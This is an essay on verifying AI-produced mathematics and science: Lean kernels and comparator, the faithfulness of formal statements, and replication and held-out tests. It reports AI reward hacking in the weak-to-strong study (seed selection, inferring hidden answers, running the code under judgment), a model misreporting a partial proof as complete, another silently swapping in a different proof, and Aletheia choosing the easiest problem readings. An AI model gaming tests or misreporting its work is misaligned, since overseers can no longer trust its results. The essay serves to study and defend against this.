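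An extra axiom may be legitimate, for example if it stands for an important published result that would be too hard to formalise. But Rute (2025) warned in a discussion among Lean users that "every axiom makes the proof twice as hard to trust". Other axioms stand for calculations that the apprentice ran as compiled code because the kernel would have taken too long. The mentor then has to trust Lean's compiler as well, and external kernels cannot recheck the calculation.

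The list can also change for harmless reasons. Artificial Wasteland gives a one-line theorem about even numbers that uses two of the standard axioms under Lean 4.35.0 and all three under 4.36.0. The theorem and its proof stayed the same, but the newer version of Lean fills in one routine step differently.

### Lean's ladder of checks

*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, describes four levels of checking. Each level includes the protection of the ones above it in the table.

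| Check | What it does | What it newly protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Double check marks in the editor | Show that the kernel has accepted a proof of this theorem | Gaps in this proof and honest bugs in tactics |
| List of axioms | Shows every axiom the theorem depends on | Gaps and extra axioms in earlier theorems |
| lean4checker | Runs the stored proofs through the kernel again | Code that adds theorems without sending them to the kernel |
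| comparator, with an external kernel | Compares the theorem with a trusted statement and checks the proof outside the apprentice's reach | Code that alters the meaning of the statement, and bugs in only one kernel |

How strict a check a mentor should use depends on whether the proof is "honest" or "malicious". In the developers' terms, an honest proof may contain mistakes but is a real attempt to prove the theorem, while malicious code is designed to mislead the user or exploit bugs. They class "un-reviewed AI-generated proofs and programs" as malicious, and the current version of the Lean Language Reference recommends always using comparator if a proof might be malicious.

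This precaution makes sense because of reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. If developers reward a model whenever its code compiles, it might learn to exploit a bug in the kernel. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean's kernels, considers this concern theoretical so far, and writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to.

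To use comparator, the mentor writes the theorem's statement in a separate file and lists the axioms that the proof may use. The program compiles the apprentice's code in a sandbox and exports the proof. Outside the sandbox, it checks that the apprentice proved exactly the mentor's statement, using only the permitted axioms, and runs the whole proof through the kernel again. It can also run the proof through nanoda, a second kernel that Chris Bailey wrote independently in another programming language. Lean's sample configuration has nanoda switched off, so a mentor who copies it has to turn nanoda on to get this second check.

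Anthropic checked the Fermat proof in this way. The build used the three standard axioms and had no gaps. Comparator confirmed the statement, and nanoda, slightly modified for speed, accepted every part.

### The kernel bugs of summer 2026

In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed two serious bugs in the official kernel within a week. Patrick Hulin had found the first bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. As the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains, a malicious program could use this bug to get any statement accepted, but only by running in the same process as the kernel, where it could already cheat in simpler ways. The bug did not affect Comparator, because it keeps the apprentice's code away from the kernel.

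The second bug could also get past comparator. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

Kumar's code had no gaps or extra axioms, and the official kernel accepted it, but the proof was invalid. de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel had skipped a check on one part of a complicated kind of definition, so it could accept a proof of False, Lean's name for a proposition that can never be true. Every statement follows from False, so the kernel could have accepted a supposed proof of any statement. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the problem to a short example and reported it on 28 July.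 Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour and released a new version the same day.

The disproof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, through a bug unrelated to the one in the official kernel. That bug was already fixed in the latest version of nanoda, so a mentor using it would have caught the problem. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because its author had adapted that part from the official code. A second checker adds little if it shares the first one's mistakes, as Schwartz found with his three AI models.

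An honest mistake is extremely unlikely to trigger two unrelated bugs at once. This is less reassuring if an apprentice is trying to get a false proof accepted, because it can search for code that passes both kernels. Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug, however, so an honest apprentice was very unlikely to do so by accident. The false result was also conspicuous, because mathematicians would closely examine any disproof of the Collatz conjecture. An invalid proof of a plausible lemma might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

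Lawrence Paulson, who developed the rival proof assistant Isabelle, argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that the trouble lies in Lean's design, because its kernel does too much. Systems such as HOL Light build complicated definitions outside the kernel, from a few simple principles, so a mistake in that work cannot produce a contradiction. He also wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

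That last point was partly out of date within two days. On 1 August de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had searched the official kernel with an AI model specialised in cybersecurity and found more mistakes. Nanoda caught all of them. This shows that a second kernel can catch errors in the first, although these bugs came from a deliberate search, not from false theorems that someone had believed. Paulson's argument for smaller kernels still stands, and Lean's developers are now simplifying theirs.

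### Kernels with proofs of their own

By October, Lean came with four additional kernels and a command that runs a project through all of them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes nanoda, lean4lean and two new kernels, con-leche and con-ron. A public collection called the Lean Kernel Arena had 36 checkers by December.

Con-leche is the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proven consistent. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts can be interpreted in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. If the set theory is consistent, the checking procedure cannot accept a proof of False. The kernel is fast enough for everyday use and can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds with eight threads.

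Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. A bug in that kernel would matter here only if the proof happened to exploit it, and anyone who suspects this can check the same proof with another kernel.

The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still have a bug. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and to prove that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same procedure. An error in Lean's compiler is very unlikely to also appear in the Rust compiler, so a mentor who runs both versions is much better protected than one who runs con-leche alone.

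In November 2026 Levent Alpöge published an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, and the people who rushed to check it used con-leche, one of these kernels.

### What a mentor still has to trust

Lean's logic could in principle be inconsistent, in which case even a perfect kernel would accept false theorems, but this is very unlikely. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that shows how to translate standard set theory into the kind of logic Lean uses, and how to translate a version of that logic back into set theory with added axioms about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in that version would therefore also be a contradiction in this stronger set theory. No proof can remove the doubt entirely, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent theory of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. But mathematicians already accept nearly all of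 this risk when they rely on ordinary set theory.

The compiler and the hardware could also fail. A faulty memory chip might change one bit and turn a rejection into an acceptance. One of Lean's new checks uses a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects certain kinds of memory corruption. Checking a proof on several different machines also makes it very unlikely that the same fault will recur. Comparator and its sandbox could have bugs too.

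For an AI-written proof that has passed comparator and several up-to-date kernels, these risks are far smaller than the risk that a human referee will miss an error in a long paper. The much greater danger is that the apprentice has proved the wrong statement.

### Whether machine checking is an appeal to authority

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, raises a different objection in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He believes claims verified in Lean, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". Following Descartes, he thinks mathematicians should accept a claim only once they have convinced themselves of it. By that standard, he does not know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them.

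Friedman draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover trying to establish a claim and a skeptic who resists until the argument forces agreement. Lean mechanizes the skeptic's role. But Friedman's teachers challenged his arguments even when they probably didn't doubt his conclusions, and he regards this as part of his training. Mathematicians also sharpen their intuitions about a claim by questioning it, and they get none of this from a proof assistant's certificate.

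Hales puts reliability first, valuing mathematics for its consistency and for the dependable support it gives to science and civilisation. An engineer who relies on a theorem needs it to be true, whether or not she has read the proof. A formal proof meets that need well because software has checked it down to the foundations.

Friedman and Hales disagree mainly about what mathematicians should want from a proof, and less about whether a checked theorem is true. For a mentor who has to answer only for correctness, Friedman's standard is too demanding, since hardly any mathematician meets it for results outside their own specialism. Most number theorists are completely sure of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to Buzzard, but many of them must be relying on colleagues who have studied the proof. He adds that some published papers assume results that are only "known to the experts". Lean is a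 better authority than such experts because anyone can inspect the kernel, list the axioms and run the check again. Rerunning the check of the Fermat proof, though, takes 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, so anyone without that hardware has to take the word of the few people who have run it.

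## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

A formal statement is faithful if it means the same as the statement it stands for. A proof is valid if every step follows by the rules of logic. Kernels can check validity with near certainty, but a valid proof can still prove the wrong theorem if the formal statement is unfaithful.

### How a statement can go wrong

Buzzard illustrates the problem in Xena with a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, much like this one:

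```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

The second line means that for all natural numbers x, y, z and n, if n is at least 3, then xⁿ + yⁿ does not equal zⁿ. The statement looks right but is false, because 0 is a natural number in Lean and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean compiles it anyway, because the code only defines a proposition without proving it. Requiring x, y and z to be positive would fix the statement.

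This mistake would probably come to light, since no sound kernel will accept a proof of a false statement. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. *KAPPA* (She and Wang, 2026) gives an example from statistics. If a share p of a population has some property, the variance of the share found in a random sample of n people is p(1 − p)/n. The claim is that a single constant C keeps this variance at or below C/n for every n, which is true with C = 1/4. If the formal statement lets C depend on n, it would hold even if larger samples did nothing to reduce the variance, because C could grow with n. In Lean, the two versions differ only in whether "there is a C" comes before or after "for every n".

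A definition can also hide a mistake. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of the smallest natural number n for which n = x + y has no solution in natural numbers. There is no such n, because x = n and y = 0 always works. But Lean's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. Code that defines n with this function therefore sets n to 0, and Lean will accept proofs about it.

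An apprentice that can revise both the statement and the proof until Lean accepts them will tend to remove misstatements that make the theorem too hard to prove and keep those that make it too easy. For *Paper2Lean* (2026), four experts in mathematical optimisation compared 494 AI-written formal statements with the 20 papers they came from and found 473 (95.7%) faithful. Lean had accepted the code containing all 21 unfaithful statements. Those 21 came from seven papers, so the formal versions of about a third of the papers would have been inadequate for a mentor who needed every statement in a paper to be faithful.

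### When the statement is too long to read

Once the kernels have checked the proof, the mentor's main remaining job is to read the statement. This is usually far less work than reading the proof. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line of Lean, and Anthropic's proof takes about 13 million. The line is easy to read because it uses only whole numbers and powers, whose definitions in Mathlib many people have checked.

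Other statements need definitions that Mathlib lacks. In November 2026, a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in algebraic geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of new code. Stating a conjecture requires no proof, but an error in any of the definitions could change what it means.

The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite groups, the mathematical objects that describe symmetry. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company directed dozens of AI agents to formalise the classification in 24 days, producing about 43.1 million lines of Lean. Buzzard estimates that the meaning of the formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of Lean, which would take 93 hours to read at a minute a line. They include definitions of the sporadic groups, 26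 exceptional cases that fit none of the regular families. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully.

He considers the proof itself the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If the apprentice had defined one sporadic group wrongly, and so listed some other group in its place, the real group would be missing, the claim that the list is complete would be false, and the proof should have failed. The proof is weaker evidence that the list contains nothing extra. If a faulty definition added a group that does not belong, every finite simple group would still be on the list, and a proof of completeness would still go through.

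A second set of definitions would help. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) separately constructs 15 of the sporadic groups and proves their sizes and simplicity. If someone proved in Lean that Axiom's versions match these, a mentor would have good reason to trust both. The other 11 sporadic groups, including the largest, the Monster, would remain unchecked in this way.

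### What the Lean code in the October release covers

Buzzard counts 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code. In around 38 cases, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and some of it covers only intermediate results. OpenAI had never claimed that the code always stated the main theorem, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published while some formalisations were still incomplete.

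One of these papers claims an unrestricted proof of Lech's conjecture, which has been open since 1960. The conjecture says that a ring's multiplicity, a number that measures how far the ring is from being well behaved at a point, cannot fall when one passes to a larger ring of a certain kind. The main theorem in the Lean code, however, is only the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement in its own right. A mentor who saw the PDF beside code that compiled could easily conclude that Lean had confirmed the whole conjecture. Running comparator with OpenAI's own statement file would not correct this mistake, because comparator would confirm only the corollary.

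The remaining 252 or so theorems may not all be faithful. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that many of the release's written and formal versions "diverge in subtle or significant ways".

The gap between the formal statement and the intended claim can also be small and easy to describe. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that OpenAI's December papers claim infinitely many exotic four-dimensional spheres, while the Lean proof establishes one. One is enough to disprove the smooth Poincaré conjecture, but a mentor who needs the stronger result has to rely on the written papers.

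### Whether a formal proof supports the written one

Bastounis and colleagues raise a different problem, which remains even when the formal statement is faithful. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. To formalise a written proof, an AI system revises its code until Lean accepts it as a proof of the formal statement.
2. Lean checks whether the code proves that statement. It does not compare the steps in the code with the steps in the written proof.
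3. The AI system can therefore repair a mistake or use a different argument. If the written proof is wrong, it has to do one of these to succeed.
4. So Lean's acceptance of the code does not show that the written proof is correct.

They tested the third premise with a small example. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a proof of this that wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, but the expression is 1. They asked the model to write "this argument" in Lean. It instead returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A user who saw only that the code compiled would have thought the original proof was correct.

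The argument is sound, but it applies only to the written proof. If the formal statement is faithful and the kernel is right, the theorem is true even if the written proof is wrong. Bastounis and colleagues accept this.

Their main example is OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in finite time. They compared two intermediate estimates in the written proof with the closest results in the Lean code. In the first, the written proof controls m derivatives of one function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The Lean result is weaker because it requires m + 5. For the second estimate, which concerns pressure, the Lean code uses a different method to prove a different bound, which depends on an extra quantity.

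These mismatches mean that Lean has not confirmed the two estimates as OpenAI wrote them, so a mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative estimate elsewhere should check it first. But the mismatches do not show that either estimate is false, and Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. The mismatches also do not cast doubt on the blow-up itself, because the Lean proof establishes it with its own estimates. Avigad and colleagues have little doubt that the result is correct, although they find the written proof mostly incomprehensible.

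Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI system can translate every mathematical text faithfully. To translate a sentence about "the smallest n such that…", the system may need to know whether such an n exists, and no algorithm can decide this in every case. This limit matters less to a mentor, who needs a faithful translation of one theorem. The *Paper2Lean* results suggest that AI systems usually translate theorems faithfully in at least one field.

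### Correct answers to the wrong question

An apprentice can also answer the wrong question in ordinary language. In December 2025 Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on its Gemini model, on 700 problems from a website that collects the questions of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The site listed all of them as open. Aletheia includes an AI verifier, which left 212 answers as potentially correct. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report that human mathematicians found 12 of these too ambiguous to mark and graded the other 200:

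| Grade | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but only on a reading Erdős did not intend | 50 | 25% |
| Correct on the intended reading | 13 | 6.5% |

A perfect validity check would have removed the 137 flawed answers and passed the other 63, but 50 of those 63 (79%) answered the wrong question.

The usual cause was that nobody had told Aletheia which conventions the website used. "Convolution", for instance, can mean two ways of combining functions. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by Aletheia's developers, adds that the model tended to choose whichever reading was easiest to answer, even when an expert would have seen at once that it was wrong, and compares this to reward hacking. Telling the apprentice the conventions would remove many of the easy readings, though perhaps not its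 tendency to look for them. Google DeepMind had a substantially stronger model by January 2026, so the exact shares are out of date.

Sometimes the mistake was in the source. In problem 75, Erdős asked for an infinite graph (a network of points and links) with certain properties. Aletheia found one by a correct and non-trivial argument. Outside experts then said that Erdős had also meant to limit the graph's size. The website had copied the problem accurately from one of his papers, which omitted this condition. A formal statement could therefore have matched the paper exactly and still missed what he meant. Feng and colleagues found that working out what problems were meant to ask, together with searching for earlier solutions, was the longest and hardest part of the project.

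### Comparing the statement before proving it

KAPPA, software by She and Wang for checking statistics papers, reviews each formal statement before trying to prove it. One Claude agent drafts a Lean version of a numbered result. A second agent compares the draft with the paper, including its conditions, its constants and the order of phrases such as "for every" and "there is". If the draft passes, KAPPA records a fingerprint of it so that any later change will show. Another agent then tries to prove the statement by following the paper's proof step by step. If a step fails, the agent must leave a gap, even if it could find another way. Unlike ordinary autoformalisation, KAPPA therefore also tests the paper's written argument.

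Each result gets one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | What a person still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Verified unconditionally | Lean accepts a proof of the whole statement by the paper's route | That the formal statement is faithful |
| Verified conditionally | The same, but the proof assumes certain listed facts, such as a theorem the paper cites | Faithfulness and the listed facts |
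| Issue recorded | A second agent has confirmed a problem in the statement or proof, if possible with a counterexample in Lean | The reported problem and how much it matters |
| Unfinished | KAPPA reached no conclusion, for example because Mathlib lacks something the proof needs | The result itself |

She and Wang tested KAPPA on three published papers whose authors later issued corrections. The agents saw only the uncorrected versions and had no network access. KAPPA found the published error in each paper, at the step identified in its correction.

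The first paper concerns e-values, which measure evidence against a hypothesis and should average at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. The paper claimed that a certain e-value keeps this property no matter when the researcher stops collecting data. KAPPA built a counterexample from a single coin toss. When the researcher stops, the e-value is 3/2 for one outcome and 1 for the other, so it averages 5/4. The errors in the other two papers were gaps in the proofs of true results. KAPPA also reported nine problems that no correction mentions, and She and Wang confirmed them all by hand. Most were minor, such as a missing condition in an extreme case.

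They also gave the papers to Claude Opus 5.5 with Lean but without KAPPA. Like KAPPA, it found the three published errors, but it classified only 20 of the 23 results correctly, while KAPPA classified all 23 correctly. It also reported one theorem as proved when its code covered only one of the two cases, and its summary did not mention the restriction. She and Wang discovered this only by reading every file. KAPPA's reviewing agent rejected an unfaithful draft in one of the three papers, partly because the draft assumed something false, which would have made the theorem vacuously true.

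These results are encouraging, but She and Wang knew the corrections when they chose the three papers, and two of the corrections were already public when the models' training data ended. They checked 42 results once each, including those in four short papers written for the purpose, and consider this too few to estimate error rates. Checking each of the three published papers took two to three hours and cost $36 to $65.

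The main weakness is that faithfulness still depends on AI reviewers. In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the faithfulness checks. Meta counted 56% of the target statements in one book as formalised, but Jack McCarthy, quoted by Bastounis and colleagues, examined the book and could not find one that was accurate. KAPPA's reviewers appear to be much better, but its drafting and reviewing agents are all Claude models and could misread a sentence in the same way.

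### What a mentor who cannot read Lean can do

Learning to read Lean statements takes much less time than learning to write proofs. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) describes taking a course in which he was probably the worst student. About ten hours of class time were still enough for him to check with confidence that AI had formalised his own papers correctly. He already knew exactly what his theorems meant, so a mentor working outside their field would find this harder.

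Some tools let a mentor compare the conditions one at a time. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) lists each condition of the Lean theorem beside the corresponding assumption in the paper, and marks any condition missing from the paper. An author can go through the list without reading the Lean proofs. An unexpected condition matters because it may restrict the theorem to an easy case.

A mentor can also ask the apprentice to test the statement on simple examples. Setting x, y and z to 0 and n to 3 shows that the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem is false. If a theorem is about a new kind of object, the apprentice should prove that at least one such object exists, because a statement about all objects of an impossible kind is automatically true. KAPPA leaves this check to a person in one of its test papers. The theorem there concerns a kind of random process that the software had defined by its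 properties without constructing an example.

Another AI model can look for differences between the paper and the code. Bastounis and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra do this for the two Navier–Stokes estimates, and it described each mismatch in a little over three minutes. But they had told it where to look, and a report of no differences would have been much weaker evidence. A model can also translate the Lean code back into English, but this has a similar limitation because the translation may be unfaithful too.

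If the result matters, the mentor should ask someone who reads Lean to write or approve the formal statement before the apprentice starts, with its conventions and intended meaning spelled out. Comparator can then confirm that the apprentice proved exactly that statement. Writing or approving the statement may take the specialist only a few minutes if Mathlib already has the definitions. When the apprentice has to write thousands of lines of new definitions, someone has to check those too. Until then, the mentor should describe the theorem as proved only under unreviewed definitions.

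## Replication and held-out tests for experimental claims

Somebody has to make a drug or a new alloy and test it to find out whether the drug lowers blood pressure or the alloy resists rust, because a proof assistant cannot check such claims. If the measurement is a good test of the claim, the mentor may be able to accept the result without understanding how the apprentice arrived at it.

### Protein designs that a laboratory could test

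Many drugs work by binding to a particular protein in the body. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory evidence that proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs bind to five chosen targets. OpenAI's partner Onava made 322 of these small proteins and tested each against its target. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* that 35 of them (10.9%) bound.

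A biologist could accept this result without knowing why GPT-6.2 chose those shapes. The low success rate need not matter much to her, because the test also identifies the 287 failures, and she may need only one protein that works.

But the result she could accept is narrow. A protein can bind to its target and still do nothing useful, and Faisal notes that OpenAI published no data on potency or toxicity. The experiment also doesn't show what GPT-6.2 could do alone, because a specialised model chose the amino-acid sequences for its shapes and two others picked which candidates to make. RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, had a success rate of 19% in its original paper, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026). That rate is only loosely comparable, since different laboratories ran the tests.

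Laboratory tests can also be wrong. If this test wrongly showed binding for 2% of the nearly 300 proteins that don't bind, about 6 of the 35 hits, or 17%, would be false. Retesting only the 35 hits, preferably with a different technique, would remove most of these errors with about a ninth of the original effort. Retesting matters most for the claim that the method worked on all five targets, because only one design bound to the target TrkA, while another target accounted for 18 of the hits.

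OpenAI also tested its models on computational benchmarks, but this evidence is weaker because some of the benchmarks used protein structures that were already public. OpenAI acknowledges that the models may have memorised some of these structures. The models could not have memorised whether a new protein would bind, because nobody had made it yet.

### Reproduction, replication and held-out tests

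Suppose a doctor gives an AI apprentice the blood tests of 200 patients from one hospital and asks for a rule that predicts which patients will relapse. The apprentice returns a rule and says it is right for 90% of them.

Reproducing a result means getting it again from the same data and methods. Here, the doctor or a colleague reruns the apprentice's code on the same 200 patients. If the rule is right for only 70% of them, the apprentice may have miscalculated, left out some patients or made up the figure.

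A held-out test uses data that the apprentice did not have while developing the method. The doctor could have set aside another 50 patients before the work began. A rule with enough adjustable parts can fit chance patterns in almost any 200 patients, which is called overfitting. An overfitted rule would pass the reproduction but do badly on the other 50.

A replication tests the claim with new data or a new experiment, for example using patients from another hospital. Suppose that technicians at the first hospital had processed the sickest patients' samples on a different machine, and the rule was detecting which machine had been used. The rule would pass the held-out test, because the hospital had processed those 50 patients' samples in the same way. It would probably fail at the other hospital.

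| Check | Errors it can expose | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Miscalculation, missing data, invented figures | Overfitting, faulty data, an unsuitable method |
| Held-out test | Overfitting | Faults that the held-out data share with the original data |
| Replication | Chance findings, faults peculiar to one data set or laboratory | Faults that both experiments share, a wrong explanation |

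Onava's experiment tested GPT-6.2's designs on data that the model did not have when it made them. If a second laboratory repeated the experiment, that would be a replication.

A failed replication can also mislead. If each new design has the same 10.9% chance of binding, a second laboratory that tests only ten will see all ten fail about 32% of the time. The mentor should therefore ask how likely the replication was to succeed if the claim were true.

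### What scientists found when they checked Kosmos

Kosmos is an AI system from Edison Scientific. A scientist gives it a data set and a research goal, and it works for up to 12 hours before writing its reports. On average it writes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers per run, far more than a mentor could go through. It links each statement in a report to the code or paper it came from.

Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, took 102 statements from three reports and asked expert scientists to label each one as supported or refuted. The scientists did their own analyses or searched the literature, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had relied on. A plausible-looking program therefore could not sway them. The counts in this table follow from the published percentages:

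| Type of statement | Accurate | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis of the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

A synthesis statement can fail in more ways than the others. If it depends on one analysis and one claim from the literature, and errors in the two are independent, both will be right about 70% of the time (0.855 × 0.821). Even when both are right, Kosmos can draw the wrong conclusion from them. Interpretation is also less clear-cut than analysis, so reasonable experts might disagree about some of the refuted statements. With only 19 synthesis statements, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%.

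In one run, a sound analysis led to a doubtful interpretation. Kosmos had to work out how cooling protects the brain from injury, using measurements from the brains of 17 mice. For the 15 most affected substances, its estimates almost exactly matched those in a human analysis that had not yet been published. Both analyses used the same mice, so this was a reproduction, and the match would have been just as close if the samples had been contaminated.

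Kosmos also concluded that the cooled brains were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA, rather than making more from scratch. The data showed how much of each substance was present, but not how fast the brain was making it, so Mitchener and colleagues don't consider the conclusion about new production definitive. More analysis of the same data could not settle it, and someone would have to run an experiment that follows the substances over time.

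For a mentor, the most useful result is that Kosmos was least reliable on statements that interpret the findings, which are the ones most likely to appear in a paper's abstract. Its overall accuracy of 79.4% does not show this.

### Anthropic's automated weak-to-strong researcher

In machine learning, a mentor can often run a held-out test within hours. Wen, Qiu and colleagues used such tests in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* to let AI agents work on a problem in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend.

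To study how to train an AI system that is more capable than its supervisor, researchers use a weak AI model in place of the human supervisor. The weak model labels training examples, making some mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. Ideally, the strong model will perform as well as if it had learned from correct labels. In the main task, the models judged which of two chatbot replies was better.

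#### Performance gap recovered

Researchers measure success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W),

where W is the weak model's score, S is the strong model's score after training with the method, and C is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. A PGR of 0 means that the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means that it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

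For example, suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would be right 80% of the time if trained on correct labels. A method that gets the strong model to 70% has a PGR of 10/20, or 0.5. In this example, a PGR of 0.23 would mean 64.6% accuracy, and 0.97 would mean 79.4%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. Their combined 800 hours of work cost about $18,000. Each agent had its own workspace and a different suggested direction, and all nine shared code and findings. They proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and decided what to try next.

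The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because they could invent new methods whereas the two people were tuning old ones. But the difference is large, and a mentor could easily see from the score which ideas had worked, without following 800 hours of research.

#### Why the test set was no longer held out

Wen and colleagues removed the correct answers from the agents' workspaces. Agents submitted their predictions to a separate server, which returned a PGR, but they could submit as often as they liked. An agent that tries many versions and keeps the one with the best score is using the test to develop its method. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set had in effect become a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods.

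Choosing the best of many noisy scores makes a method look better than it is. Suppose 200 methods all have a true PGR of 0.20, and their measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best measured score will be about 0.34 on average. Noise this large could not explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97, but it could easily determine which of several good methods came first.

The agents also reward hacked. Some retrained a model with many random seeds and built on whichever version happened to score best. Others worked out a few of the hidden answers from changes in their scores. On the mathematics and coding tasks, agents got the right answers without learning from the weak model, for example by running the code they were supposed to judge. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Only a very strict limit on submissions,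 around ten over hundreds of hours, stopped the tricks.

*Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, says that the company detected and disqualified the entries that used such tricks. A mentor can't be sure of having found every trick, so they need a test that the agents could not have used during their work.

#### Whether the ideas worked elsewhere

The researchers applied the two best ideas from the chat task to new data sets in mathematics and coding, changing only their settings. Only the best idea transferred to both, with a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, the latter still twice the human baseline. The second-best idea reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on coding.

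The runner-up failed because it relied heavily on the guesses the strong model made before training, which were much worse for code than for mathematics. A mentor could have predicted this problem from knowing how the method worked, but not from its score on the chat task alone.

The researchers also tried an idea on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The score improved by 0.5 points, which could be noise. Anthropic's summary calls this idea the most effective one, but Wen and colleagues identify it as a different method, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task. So the trial doesn't show that the 0.97 method would fail in production. The trial tested one idea with one simple way of scoring, and Wen and colleagues suspect that a better implementation might have worked.

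On this evidence, a mentor could accept that the best method works very well on the chat task with these two small models, and that it has some value on other tasks. The evidence does not yet support using it to train a commercial model.

New data do not help if they contain the same shortcut. Wen and colleagues built a second test set for each task from harder or different questions, to see whether the methods still worked. In mathematics and coding, methods that exploited patterns in the original data did well on these sets too. A held-out test is much more convincing when someone collected the data separately, for a different purpose.

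### A follow-up with more tests

Chen, Wen and Kirchner published a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, in August 2026. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, in small AI models. Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours, trying to improve the model's scores on three to five benchmarks.

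The score for each benchmark resembles PGR:

share of gap closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

where the baseline is the model's score before training and 1 is a perfect score. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is about 57%, but the geometric mean is 40%. A method that fails to improve one benchmark scores zero overall.

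By this measure, the best methods closed from 26% of the gap (for flattery) to 96% (for reward hacking). These figures aren't comparable with the earlier 0.97, because the ceiling here is perfect behaviour rather than what the same model could learn from correct labels.

The researchers also made it harder for the agents to adapt their methods to the tests:

- The agents never saw the test questions, and nobody told them about an extra held-out benchmark for each behaviour.
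- Before each experiment, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method, which it could not change once it saw the result.
- An AI monitor read the code and rejected methods that used forbidden data, and another rejected papers that did not match the code.
- Methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities were disqualified, whatever their safety score.

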